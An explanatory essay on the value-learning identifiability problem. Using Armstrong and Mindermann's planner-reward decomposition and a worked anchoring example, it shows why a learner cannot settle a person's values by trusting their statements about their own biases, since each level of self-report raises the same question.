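# The regress problem when value learners trust people's statements about their own biases

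## What can be read off a person's behaviour about their values and their mistakes?

Value learning is the study of artificial intelligence systems that infer what people want from what they do and say. People make mistakes, so their behaviour reflects their errors as well as their values, and such a system, called a value learner, has to tell the two apart. A statement like "that was a mistake" is itself behaviour, so the learner needs some view of the speaker's reliability before it can use the statement. Any further statement about the speaker's reliability raises the same question, which creates the regress problem. This problem arises from a more general result about behaviour.

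The usual technical approach to value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that a designer has specified. In chess, the designer can write 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write such a reward for a task like scrambling an egg, so inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the field and its counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

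To infer reward from behaviour, a learner needs a theory of how reward produces behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe the standard theory, that people are rational and choose whatever maximises their expected reward, given their beliefs. In a common weaker version, noisy rationality, people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some such theory is unavoidable, and no realistic one will be free of error. The error may matter little for drivers choosing between two roads, but it matters more when people make systematic mistakes.

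### Ana's bids

Suppose Ana is bidding for a bottle of wine. Before she bids, a machine shows her a random number. She bids 40 after seeing a high number and 25 after seeing a low one. Is the gap of 15 an error, or does it reflect something she values?

Anchoring is the shift of a price or estimate towards an irrelevant number seen beforehand, and most people would call it an error. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For an ordinary bottle of wine, the 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered $8.64 on average, and the 20% with the highest offered $27.91. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

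The experiment compared different people, whereas Ana faces both numbers herself, so her case is more clear-cut than the data. More than 95 percent of the students still valued the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one, so they seemed to know which bottle they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people do not start with ready-made prices in mind. If so, there may be no settled figure from which Ana's 40 or her 25 departs, and calling the gap an error assumes that there is one.

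A learner that assumes noisy rationality has to conclude that Ana prefers to bid more when the number on the machine is high. Random slips would scatter her bids without regard to the number, but her bids follow it every time. To explain this pattern as a mistake, the learner has to allow for systematic bias, and then work out both what Ana wants and how she goes wrong.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

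In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a learner can infer both a person's values and their mistakes from behaviour. Their framework has three parts. The policy, π, is a full description of what the person would do in every situation, including what they would say. The reward function, R, represents the person's values crudely, by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. (*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that value learning also needs a way to express why someone values an outcome.) The planner, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases.

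A decomposition of the observed policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π. To keep the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows π perfectly. In Ana's case, it knows what she would bid for any bottle after any number. It still has to find the right p and R.

Their Theorem 1 is that the policy places no restriction on the reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The second part of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

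Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it has an awkward consequence. Whatever values we assign to Ana, even a passionate hatred of wine, some planner connects them to exactly the bids she makes.

A small version of the case illustrates these decompositions. It has two situations, a high number and a low number, and two actions, bidding 40 and bidding 25. Ana's policy is to bid 40 after the high number and 25 after the low one. A reward function assigns a score to each of the four pairs of situation and action.

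The first reading, which most people would give, is that Ana does better to bid 25 than 40 whatever number the machine shows, so 25 scores 1 and 40 scores 0 in both situations. Her planner is anchored, so after a high number it returns 40 regardless of the scores. After a low number it picks the action with the higher score, which is 25. Both bids match what she was observed to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three decompositions that fit equally well and that nobody would believe. They call these degenerate.

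The indifferent planner returns Ana's policy for any reward function, so it is compatible with one that is zero everywhere, under which Ana wants nothing.

The greedy planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. It reproduces Ana's policy when paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Under this interpretation, Ana is perfectly rational and values bidding high after high numbers and low after low ones.

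The third pair reverses both parts of the greedy one. The reward function gives −1 to whatever Ana does, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this pair, everything Ana does is against her own interests.

The same reversal works on any decomposition, including the sensible one. Any planner p has a negative, −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), which does with a reward function what p would do with the opposite one. The sign-flipped reading pairs −p with the reversed reward −R. The two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the behaviour is the same as before.

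| Reading | Score for 40 and for 25, after a high number | Score for 40 and for 25, after a low number | Planner | Which bid is a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | returns 40 after a high number; picks the best action after a low one | 40 |
| Anchored, sign-flipped | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 | returns 40 after a high number; picks the worst action after a low one | 25 |
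| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | always returns Ana's policy | neither |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | picks the best action | neither |
| Greedy, sign-flipped | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | picks the worst action | both |

Every row predicts the same two bids, but flipping the signs of the anchored reading changes which bid is the mistake. A helper who accepted the first row would talk Ana down from 40, while one who accepted the second would talk her up from 25. The second conclusion doesn't require a perverse planner. Perhaps 40 is the right bid for Ana and anchoring on the low number drags her down, which would fit her behaviour just as well.

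### Why more observation does not help

Observing more of Ana's bids can't help the learner choose between the rows of the table, because it already knows π and every row yields π. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Any bid has the same probability under every row, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares this with physics. Suppose a theory says that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but that hardly matters, because an engineer would get the same answers from either. The choice between theories of a person's preferences does matter, because a machine may go on to maximise those preferences. A reader's comment under the post gives the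 example of someone who does not take heroin. One explanation is that they do not want it. Another is that they would want it, as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and that abstaining is a mistake. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour, but a machine acting on the second would supply the drug.

Inverse reinforcement learning has long had milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them leaves the best action unchanged. Others disappear when the learner can watch the person in more environments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), citing earlier work, points out that the learner can identify the reward function if the person is fully rational and the learner can choose which tasks to set. With no assumption about rationality, the problem becomes impossible. Extra environments help only because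 the learner already knows that the person is choosing well in each of them.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, while an observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Some users misperceive outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose a user registers every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that pays off 60 percent of the time then looks to that user as if it pays off 80 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user's pattern of choices is identical to that of a user who sees outcomes correctly and whose option does pay off 80 percent of the time, however long the observer watches, and that no method based on the choices alone can tell the two apart better than guessing.

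They also showed that an observer who interferes can sometimes do better. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test works for biases that depend on what the user already believes, but it reveals nothing about some fixed misperceptions.

This does not contradict Theorem 1. A policy already includes what a person would do under intervention, so intervening reveals more of the policy but does not help choose between decompositions of it. The test succeeds because Biechy and colleagues specify in advance how both kinds of user learn and choose, and what form the bias takes. Those are assumptions about the planner, and a learner that did not make these assumptions could explain the stubborn user as someone who likes the option for its own sake.

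Armstrong and Mindermann put the same point in terms of probability. To say how likely Ana's policy is under a given reward function, a learner has to average over all the planners she might have, weighting each by its probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over planners p.

The sum is undefined without the weights P(p), which the policy does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

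### What a wrong guess could cost

A learner that doesn't know Ana's values might look for a course of action that is tolerable whatever they turn out to be, but there is a limit to how well this can work. The regret of a course of action under a reward function R is the difference between what the best course would have earned under R and what this one earns. Whatever the learner does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward function.

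Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for a machine that sees a possibly corrupted version of its true reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner takes the place of the corruption. The proof again swaps a reward for its opposite. Suppose that under R the best possible total is M, the worst is m, and the learner's course of action earns V. Its regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the learner earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, that gap is the largest possible regret, so the learner's regret under either R or −R is at least half the largest possible.

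Suppose an assistant buys wine for Ana and can bid either 40 or 25. If it always bids 25, it does perfectly if the anchored reading is right and as badly as possible if the sign-flipped one is. If it chooses by coin toss, its expected loss is half the maximum under either reading, which is the best it can guarantee her.

The bound describes the worst case but not its probability. A learner with good reason to think the sign-flipped reward improbable could disregard that reward, but observing the policy does not provide such a reason. NIPS, the machine learning conference, published its reviews of an earlier draft in 2018. One reviewer pointed out that the bound was already in Everitt and colleagues' paper and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize a different result, about simplicity.

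### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. That is why they choose general relativity over the explanation involving angels. The degenerate readings of Ana look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule them out too.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. On this measure the degenerate readings are nearly as simple as any decomposition of Ana's policy can be. Adding a short instruction, "run this planner on this reward function", to the simplest decomposition yields the policy itself. A second short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward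 of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small fixed amount longer than the simplest decomposition. The sign-flipped reading requires even less extra code, because it needs only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this much, provided that the programming language can express those few operations briefly. Ordinary languages can. The result would fail in a language rigged so that the code for the sensible reading of Ana is the single character 0, but whoever rigged it would already have to know that reading. Introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to the methods machine learning engineers use to favour simple models. He still finds it suggestive there.

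Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable decomposition, the one that matches human judgement about bias, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue informally that a reasonable planner for Ana must specify how far every kind of number shifts her bids on every kind of good. They ask, for example, why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by precisely these percentages. The policy does not supply this detail, because people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same conduct in systematically different ways, and the same person may give a different verdict if the questions come in a different order. Thinkers have also long sought a simple rule that separates values from errors, without finding one.

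Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the last of these arguments is weak evidence, and the others are qualitative. The earlier draft used the claim as a premise of a theorem. A reviewer of that draft called the claim a strong assumption without justification, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply later persuaded the reviewer.

A preference for simplicity does not single out the sensible reading, whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the degenerate readings are simpler than the sensible one. Even if it is false, the sensible reading is at best about as simple as they are, because their complexity is already close to the minimum. In both cases, the sensible reading is also tied with its own sign-flipped version. The standard notion of simplicity cannot break that tie, and whether a better one could is disputed.

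### Normative assumptions

To choose between the rows of the table, the learner needs an assumption that can't be derived from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this kind normative if it favours one decomposition over another with the same policy. One example is "A number from a random machine does not change what a bottle of wine is worth to someone." This rules out the greedy reading of Ana, in which both her bids are right, but the learner needs another normative assumption to settle whether 40 or 25 is the mistake.

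An observer's assumptions about how an agent chooses strongly affect what it can infer about the agent's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines an observer watching an agent that is itself still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's choices become good enough in the long run, it can generally recover the agent's favourite action in each situation, but not how the agent ranks the others. If it assumes a specific rule that makes better actions more probable, it can estimate the whole reward function and bound the error. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated agents with various biases and found that, if the learner models short-sightedness correctly, a short-sighted agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one, because its behaviour varies more with what it wants.

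People manage to judge one another's values and mistakes. Most strangers shown Ana's bids will say that the random number skewed them. Theorem 1 applies to these strangers as much as to any machine, because the bids fit every row of the table for them too. If they still agree, in this case and thousands of others, neither the bids alone nor luck can explain the agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which they bring to the evidence rather than derive from it.

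The inference is sound but limited. Assumptions that can't be derived from observation need not be inborn, since people may well pick them up from parents and neighbours. People also don't fully share these assumptions, as the differences between Americans and Indians indicate, and even a widely shared assumption could still be wrong about Ana.

How serious the problem is in practice depends on how hard the assumptions are to write down. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it not very hard. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, the commenter argued, that single observation is enough to discard the reading on which he always acts against his own interests. This inference requires assuming that people mostly do not do the opposite of what they want, which is a normative assumption, though hardly a controversial one. Armstrong replied that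 excluding a few absurd readings is easy but leaves a vast number of others, and that nobody has yet stated the natural assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work. He still wants to make it work, and he and Mindermann proposed looking for the missing assumptions in ordinary talk, where people constantly call one another's choices irrational and often agree in their verdicts.

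## Why do remarks about one's own mistakes seem to help, and why does the problem return?

Ordinary talk includes what people say about themselves. Suppose the learner can't tell which of Ana's bids, if either, was a mistake, so it asks her. She replies, "The high number pushed me up. I should have bid 25."

A self-assessment is a statement in which someone calls their own choice or judgement mistaken or biased. Ana's self-assessment seems to settle which reading is correct. If she is right, 40 was the mistake, as in the anchored reading. Her remark contradicts the greedy reading, under which she made no mistake, and the sign-flipped version of the anchored reading, under which she went wrong at 25.

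There are decent reasons to believe her. She chose the bid herself, and she may remember picking a figure near the one on the machine. She has no obvious motive to invent an error. People also rely on such remarks all the time. A waiter who hears "sorry, I meant the other one" changes the order without working out a theory of the customer's rationality.

Remarks about one's own mistakes can be evidence about both the reward function and the planner, which the learner is trying to find. Armstrong (2017), in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, calls regret one of the main reasons why people credit themselves with particular values, so regret over an outcome bears on the reward function. When people regret the decision itself ("Why didn't I stop to think?"), they also come to see themselves as partly irrational, which bears on the planner. Ana's reply is evidence about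 both, since she says that 25 was better for her and that the number led her away from it.

The learner can infer less than it seems from a shorter remark, "the number swayed me". With it, Ana reports only that the number affected her bid, which is true under every reading in the table. The remark sounds like a confession because the listener already believes that a random number should not affect a price. Armstrong illustrates this with an example in which the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and the complimented buyers pay more. In a second version, everyone involved knows the exchange will be broadcast to the whole world. He has not run this experiment, though he would bet on the result. He would call the effect of the random number a bias, the response to a public insult perfectly rational, and the response to a private insult something in between, so a buyer who says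 "the insult swayed me" admits very little. One of his readers adds that a buyer who greatly enjoyed being anchored might sensibly pay extra for it. Ana therefore has to say that the number *should not* have moved her, and the learner has to believe that too.

### The sword and the iPhone

In an earlier post, *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017), Armstrong used a simple example to work out what a learner gains by believing such remarks. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift. They say "I'm happy with my gift" if they get the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they get the iPhone. Most of us would conclude that they wanted the sword.

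The person's reward has four parts, each with a weight that can be negative:

- α is how much more they value getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- β is how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whichever gift they got.
- γ is an amount added to β after the sword.
- δ is an amount added to β after the iPhone.

Armstrong treats the two sentences as acts with no built-in meaning. A person might like saying one of them for any reason, just as they might like whistling.

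He allows only two planners. The planner p is fully rational and picks the action with the higher reward, while −p is fully anti-rational and picks the action with the lower one. After the sword, saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is worth β + γ, so a rational person says "happy" only if β + γ ≥ 0. After the iPhone it is worth β + δ, so a rational person says "unhappy" only if β + δ ≤ 0. Together these give

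γ ≥ −β ≥ δ for the rational planner p.

An anti-rational person says the same things only if both inequalities point the other way:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ for the anti-rational planner −p.

Neither line contains α. The person did not choose the gift, so nothing they did depended on how much they wanted the sword, and their words restrict only the weights on words. This leaves the learner with four possible kinds of person, who all talk in exactly the same way.

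| What they want | Planner | What they would prefer to say after the sword | How "happy" comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| sword | rational | "happy" | they tell the truth |
| sword | anti-rational | "unhappy" | they want to lie and fail |
| iPhone | rational | "happy" | they lie |
| iPhone | anti-rational | "unhappy" | they want to tell the truth and fail |

We now add the normative assumption that stated regret is accurate. The person said they were happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone, so α ≥ 0, which rules out the last two rows. The last row is the sign-flipped reading of the truthful sword-lover, with the planner and all four weights reversed. Neither observation nor simplicity could exclude that reading, but the regret assumption does.

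The anti-rational person in the second row remains possible. This person wants the sword and also wants to lie about it, but lies so badly that they reveal the truth. A learner that only has to pick a present can ignore the difference, because the sword is right in both remaining cases. But the choice of planner affects how the learner interprets everything else the person does. A learner that settled on −p would see the rest of their conduct as contrary to their interests, and might even offer to help them lie.

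To rule out the failed liar, Armstrong lets the person do things that make the sword more or less likely. If the person says they wanted the sword, the learner can conclude that they are rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they tried to avoid it. But the person now makes two kinds of decision, about getting gifts and about describing them, and might be rational at one and anti-rational at the other. A planner that switches between rational and anti-rational takes longer to write down than one that is rational throughout. The preference for simplicity can now help, because the regret assumption has fixed part of the reward function, which was previously free to vary. If the person's actions keep matching their words over many variations of the experiment, Armstrong concludes that they are most likely rational.

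### When to believe regret

He immediately doubts this result, because whether stated regret is accurate depends on the context. Someone who says "I'm happy with my gift" may be speaking in private, or may not even be talking about the gift in question. If they are speaking to a beloved but formal grandmother who has just given them the present, the remark is mostly evidence of good manners.

Allowing for context weakens the argument from simplicity. Someone who is frank with friends and tactful with grandmothers has a complicated planner. Once the learner has to consider complicated planners, the fully rational one loses its advantage, and the learner must again separate elaborate biases from actual values. Armstrong still thinks it helps somewhat to make the weaker assumption that stated regret is often correct. He also warns that regret must be balanced against other assumptions, or the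 result will be a machine that only minimises regret. A reader of the post imagines someone with a disorder that makes them regret every choice. That person's regret would not be evidence of their preferences, because they would express it whatever they had chosen.

Armstrong proposes asking people more questions, such as whether the regret they expressed on particular occasions was genuine. Their answers are second-level statements, which concern how far their self-assessments can be trusted. With enough of these answers, the learner could work out when to believe expressions of regret. Armstrong acknowledges that this would require another normative assumption, that people answer these meta-questions correctly.

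We can't safely assume that people generally know which evidence about their preferences is more reliable. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked people whether their written instructions or their past choices would better guide an AI system choosing lotteries for them. 56 percent picked the better guide, which is not significantly more than chance. People's answers to questions about their own statements can also depend on who is asking. If your grandmother asks whether you really liked her present, you may say yes just to be polite.

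### Putting speech into the theorem

Asking more questions does not remove the difficulty. This follows from Theorem 1, Armstrong and Mindermann's result that, for any reward function and any policy, some planner connects the two. The table of Ana's readings had only two situations and two bids to keep it small, but the theorem applies to actions of any kind.

We enlarge the set of actions to include every sentence Ana could say, up to some generous length so that the set stays finite, and call the result A′. What she says will depend on what people have asked her and on what happened earlier, so we treat each situation as the whole history up to that moment, including the numbers she has seen, the bids she has made, and every question and answer so far. We call the set of these histories S′. Armstrong and Mindermann note in a footnote that the state can encode the entire history.

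Ana's policy π′ now gives her next action or sentence for every history in S′. A reward function R′ scores her sentences as well as her bids. Theorem 1 holds for any π′ and R′ by the same proof, using a planner that returns π′ whatever R′ is. The sign flip also still works, because it doesn't depend on what the actions are.

Under π′, Ana says "I should have bid 25" when the learner asks about her bid of 40. On the anchored reading, 25 is the better bid, and Ana tells the truth because she does better by telling it. On the sign-flipped reading, 40 is the better bid and she would do better to say so, but her planner picks the false sentence because it scores lower. Other readings involve no perverse planner. Perhaps 40 is right for Ana, the low number pulled her bid down to 25, and she has read about anchoring and gives the answer expected of a well-informed person. All of these readings predict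 the same bids and the same words.

Suppose the learner then asks, "How reliable are you about mistakes of this sort?" and Ana says, "Very." π′ already included what she says in this history too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the learner knows the policy perfectly, so it knows Ana's answer before it asks. It also knows what she would say about that answer, and about each further statement, for as many levels as she can follow. Every decomposition of π′ predicts all of these statements equally well.

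The learner's difficulty therefore repeats at each level. To infer Ana's values from her bids, it needs an assumption about how the two are related. If it tries to get that assumption from her self-assessments, it needs another about how those relate to her values. If it tries to get the second assumption from her second-level statements, it needs a third about those statements. In general, the learner can use statements at level n + 1 to interpret statements at level n only if it already has some way to interpret level n + 1.

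Even if a sentence has a meaning and a bid does not, the learner can't tell whether a sentence is true just by understanding it. A learner that knows English perfectly knows what would have to be the case for "I should have bid 25" to be true, but not yet whether it is the case.

Shah reaches the same conclusion in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), which counts both what people say and what they do as behaviour. He suggests assuming that conclusions drawn from speech and from action should mostly agree, and adding rules for cases where they don't. At the time he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts, but he was optimistic about the idea. Ana's case would need such a rule, since she bid 40 but says 25. The rule would determine whether the learner treats her bid or her remark as the mistake. *Why we need a theory of human values* (2018) describes the same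 problem on a larger scale. In a world very unlike ours, regret, stated preferences and actual choices might all conflict. The learner would then need a way to choose between its methods, and it is unclear what criteria it could use.

### Asking somebody else

If Ana can't vouch for her own statements, perhaps other people can. A developer could collect many statements, pay people to mark the lies and half-truths, and train a system to discount similar ones.

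Armstrong objects that a labelled database of lies still relies on asking humans, one level up. If "I am not racist" can mislead, then so can "I was telling the truth when I said that". Having different people do the labelling means using some people's remarks and biases to assess those of others. Suppose the labellers all think, as most people do, that random numbers have no bearing on the value of wine. The system will learn to classify Ana's remark that the high number pushed her up as true. If the labellers thought that 40 was a fair price for the bottle, the system would learn to classify the same remark as false modesty. In both cases, the training could work flawlessly and the system would have learned what the labellers think.

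Armstrong imagines feeding a machine a great many statements about values, along with statements about those statements, and asks whether anyone would be comfortable treating the output as the definition of human values. He thinks this approach would not be completely useless but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases. He would rather begin by having people identify the main emotions and the stories they tell about themselves, train a system to recognise these, and only then let it interpret people's answers. He admits that this still relies on humans answering questions, but he suspects that human feedback is better at drawing some distinctions than others, so it matters which questions come first. That is plausible, though he reports no test of it. His approach would improve the labels, but we would still need to trust the people who provide them.

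Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* (2018) suggests training a system to detect lies about matters of fact, then running it on what people say about their values. Factual claims can be checked against evidence such as a receipt or a thermometer reading, so the training labels need not depend on anyone's opinion of the speaker. No such evidence exists for values, so the method works only if lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong presents this as a normative assumption. He argues that people's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about values sets off the same hesitations and grimaces.

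Even if he is right, a lie detector can't catch sincere mistakes. One of his readers observes that people who claim values they plainly lack usually believe what they say. They think of themselves as kind or fond of animals and don't notice when they act otherwise. If Ana sincerely but wrongly believes that the high number pushed her up, she will pass the test.

### Which of Ana's answers counts?

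Even if Ana is honest and thinks carefully before she speaks, the learner cannot simply adopt her view of her own mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue in a section on how much human judgement varies. They mention an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people what it was rational to choose in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants reversed their earlier verdict. People are also partly blind to their own biases. How a person decomposes someone's policy therefore depends on that person's own history and on how the issue was put to them. This also holds when people judge themselves, so they could have assessed themselves differently if their histories had been different.

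We can state the difficulty more precisely by treating speech as part of the policy. What Ana says about her bid depends on the history before she speaks. If the learner asks her immediately, she may say that she should have bid 25. If a friend first tells her how rare the bottle is, she may say that 40 was about right. If the learner first asks whether she is a careful shopper, she may say that neither bid was a mistake. All three answers belong to π′, and she could be equally sincere in each.

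"Believe what Ana says about her mistakes" is therefore an incomplete instruction. Someone has to specify which histories count, for example those in which she has had time to think, or those in which nobody has argued with her yet. Each such specification is another normative assumption. The learner could ask Ana which of her answers she stands by, but her reply will also depend on what came before it.

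If Ana's verdict changes with the order of the questions, she may have no settled verdict to uncover. A liar, by contrast, has a view and hides it, so a sufficiently clever questioner might hope to uncover it.

### Three illustrations with numbers

A real learner does not know anyone's entire policy, and it usually starts with some assumptions about how people talk. Statements can then change its conclusions, sometimes by a lot. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because those assumptions already rule out many planners. Simple calculations can show which assumption is responsible. The numbers below are invented, and the first two calculations use the earlier rule of multiplying odds by a ratio of probabilities.

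In the first illustration, the learner believes that Ana is either a reliable speaker, who always describes her mistakes correctly, or a consistent inverter, who always says the opposite of the truth about her mistakes and about herself. The learner gives odds of 9 to 1 that Ana is reliable, and then asks her, "Are you reliable?"

A reliable speaker says yes when asked whether she is reliable. An inverter also says yes, because the true answer is no and she reverses it. The answer has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Both speakers would also say yes if asked whether they are reliable about their reliability, so that answer doesn't change the odds either.

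Ana's remark about her bid does change the learner's beliefs. Suppose the learner initially has no opinion on whether 40 or 25 was the mistake, and assigns a 90 percent probability to Ana being reliable. When she says that 40 was the mistake, the odds that it was become 9 to 1. All of that confidence comes from the learner's initial odds on her reliability. If those odds had been even, the remark would have changed nothing. If they had been 9 to 1 in favour of the inverter, the learner would have concluded just as firmly that 25 was the mistake. These initial odds are the normative assumption, expressed as numbers. Armstrong notes that a learner can always build in such an assumption by adjusting its prior odds.

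Statements about one's own reliability can be informative. If an unreliable speaker answers at random instead of inverting her answers, she says "yes, I'm reliable" only half the time. A reliable speaker always says it, so Ana's yes doubles the odds that she is reliable, from 9:1 to 18:1. This works because the learner assumed that unreliable people answer in a particular way. The learner could also detect a speaker who inverts everything by asking her whether it is raining and looking out the window. That test would miss someone who is truthful about the weather and inverts only her statements about her own mistakes, which the learner has no independent way to check.

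The second illustration concerns agreement. The learner again starts with even odds between 40 and 25, and it now has three reports, all naming 40 as the mistake. They might come from Ana and two friends, or from Ana on three different days. Each report is wrong 20 percent of the time, so each is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if 40 was the mistake as it is if 25 was. If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

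4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

The odds move from even to 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.5 percent.

Suppose instead that every error comes from one shared blind spot, so that the three reports are either all right or all wrong, and the chance of being wrong is still 20 percent. The probability that all three name 40 is now 0.8 if 40 is correct and 0.2 if it is not. The ratio is 4, so the odds move only to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. This is the same as after one report, so the second and third add nothing.

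Both versions assume the same error rate, so independence accounts for the whole difference between 64 and 4. Partial independence gives less than one might hope. Let a shared fault mislead all three reports together 10 percent of the time. The rest of the time, let each report go wrong separately with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall error rate at 20 percent. The ratio for three agreeing reports is then

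0.9 × (8/9)³ ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³) ≈ 6.2,

which is far closer to 4 than to 64. A fourth agreeing report would actually lower the odds, to about 5.6 to 1. With separate errors, some disagreement becomes more likely as reports accumulate, so unbroken agreement increasingly suggests the shared fault.

It is especially hard to believe that reports are independent when they all come from one person. If Ana says that the 40 was a mistake, that she is a good judge of such mistakes, and that she knows herself well, all three statements may rest on the same memory and the same picture of herself. Her friends are a better source, but only if their reasons differ from hers. Three people who learned about anchoring from the same book will all say that the high number pushed Ana's figure up, whether or not it did.

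The third illustration uses a method from logic puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A visitor who can't tell them apart can still get a true answer by asking an islander how they would answer a question. The learner likewise asks Ana, "If I asked you whether the 40 was a mistake, would you say yes?"

Suppose the bid of 40 was a mistake. A reliable Ana would say yes to the direct question, so she truthfully answers yes to the longer one. An Ana who inverts everything would say no to the direct question, so the true answer to the longer one is no. She inverts that too and says yes. The two inversions cancel, like the two minus signs in a sign-flipped reading. If the bid was not a mistake, both versions of Ana say no by the same reasoning. The learner therefore finds out whether the bid was a mistake, but not whether Ana is reliable.

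The cancellation happens only if Ana's errors take the same form at both levels. She may instead be wrong about her bids and right about what she would say, or the other way round. The table shows all four combinations for a case where the 40 was a mistake, so the correct answer is yes.

| About her bids | About what she would say | Answer to the direct question | Answer to the longer question |
|---|---|---|---|
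| accurate | accurate | yes | yes |
| inverted | inverted | no | yes |
| inverted | accurate | no | no |
| accurate | inverted | yes | no |

If errors at the two levels always occur together, the longer question never fails. If they are independent and each occurs 20 percent of the time, the longer answer is correct when Ana makes either no error or two:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The direct question would have been right 80 percent of the time, so the extra level has reduced accuracy. A third level with another independent 20 percent error lowers accuracy to about 61 percent, and further levels bring it closer to 50 percent.

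The inverted-then-accurate row probably fits ordinary people best. Suppose the high number raised Ana's bid without her knowing it. Asked whether her bid of 40 was a mistake, she says no. Asked whether she would say yes to that question, she again says no, and this second answer is correct, because a person can be wrong about why she made a bid and still know what she would say about it.

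## Is this an endless regress or one gap met repeatedly?

The word "regress" suggests a chain with no end. Applied to a learner that relies on Ana's statements, it can mean any of three things:

- Each statement needs support from a statement one level up, so the learner's trust always rests on something it has not yet justified.
- The learner meets the same underdetermination afresh at every level and has to resolve it each time.
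- There is only one underdetermination, and it covers every level at once, because Ana's policy already contains every statement she would make.

The last description is the most exact. Suppose Ana says of her bid after the high number, "The 40 was a mistake" (S₁). The learner asks whether S₁ is true, and she says it is (S₂). It then asks whether S₂ is true, and she says it is (S₃).

S₁ is true exactly when the reward function scores 25 above 40 in that situation. S₂ is true exactly when S₁ is, S₃ exactly when S₂ is, and so on, so the statements are either all true or all false, however long the series runs. They are all true on the anchored reading and all false on the sign-flipped reading, though Ana says the same words in both cases.

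One comparison between two scores therefore determines whether the statement at each level is true. A learner that knew which bid was better would need no separate assumption about S₂ or S₃, but going up a level doesn't help it find out which bid is better. If Ana disowned one of her remarks, the pattern of true and false statements would change, but the scores and her words would still determine it.

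The length of the series makes no difference either. If Ana lost patience and stopped after S₃, the learner would be no better off, because it already had the same difficulty when it had only her bids.

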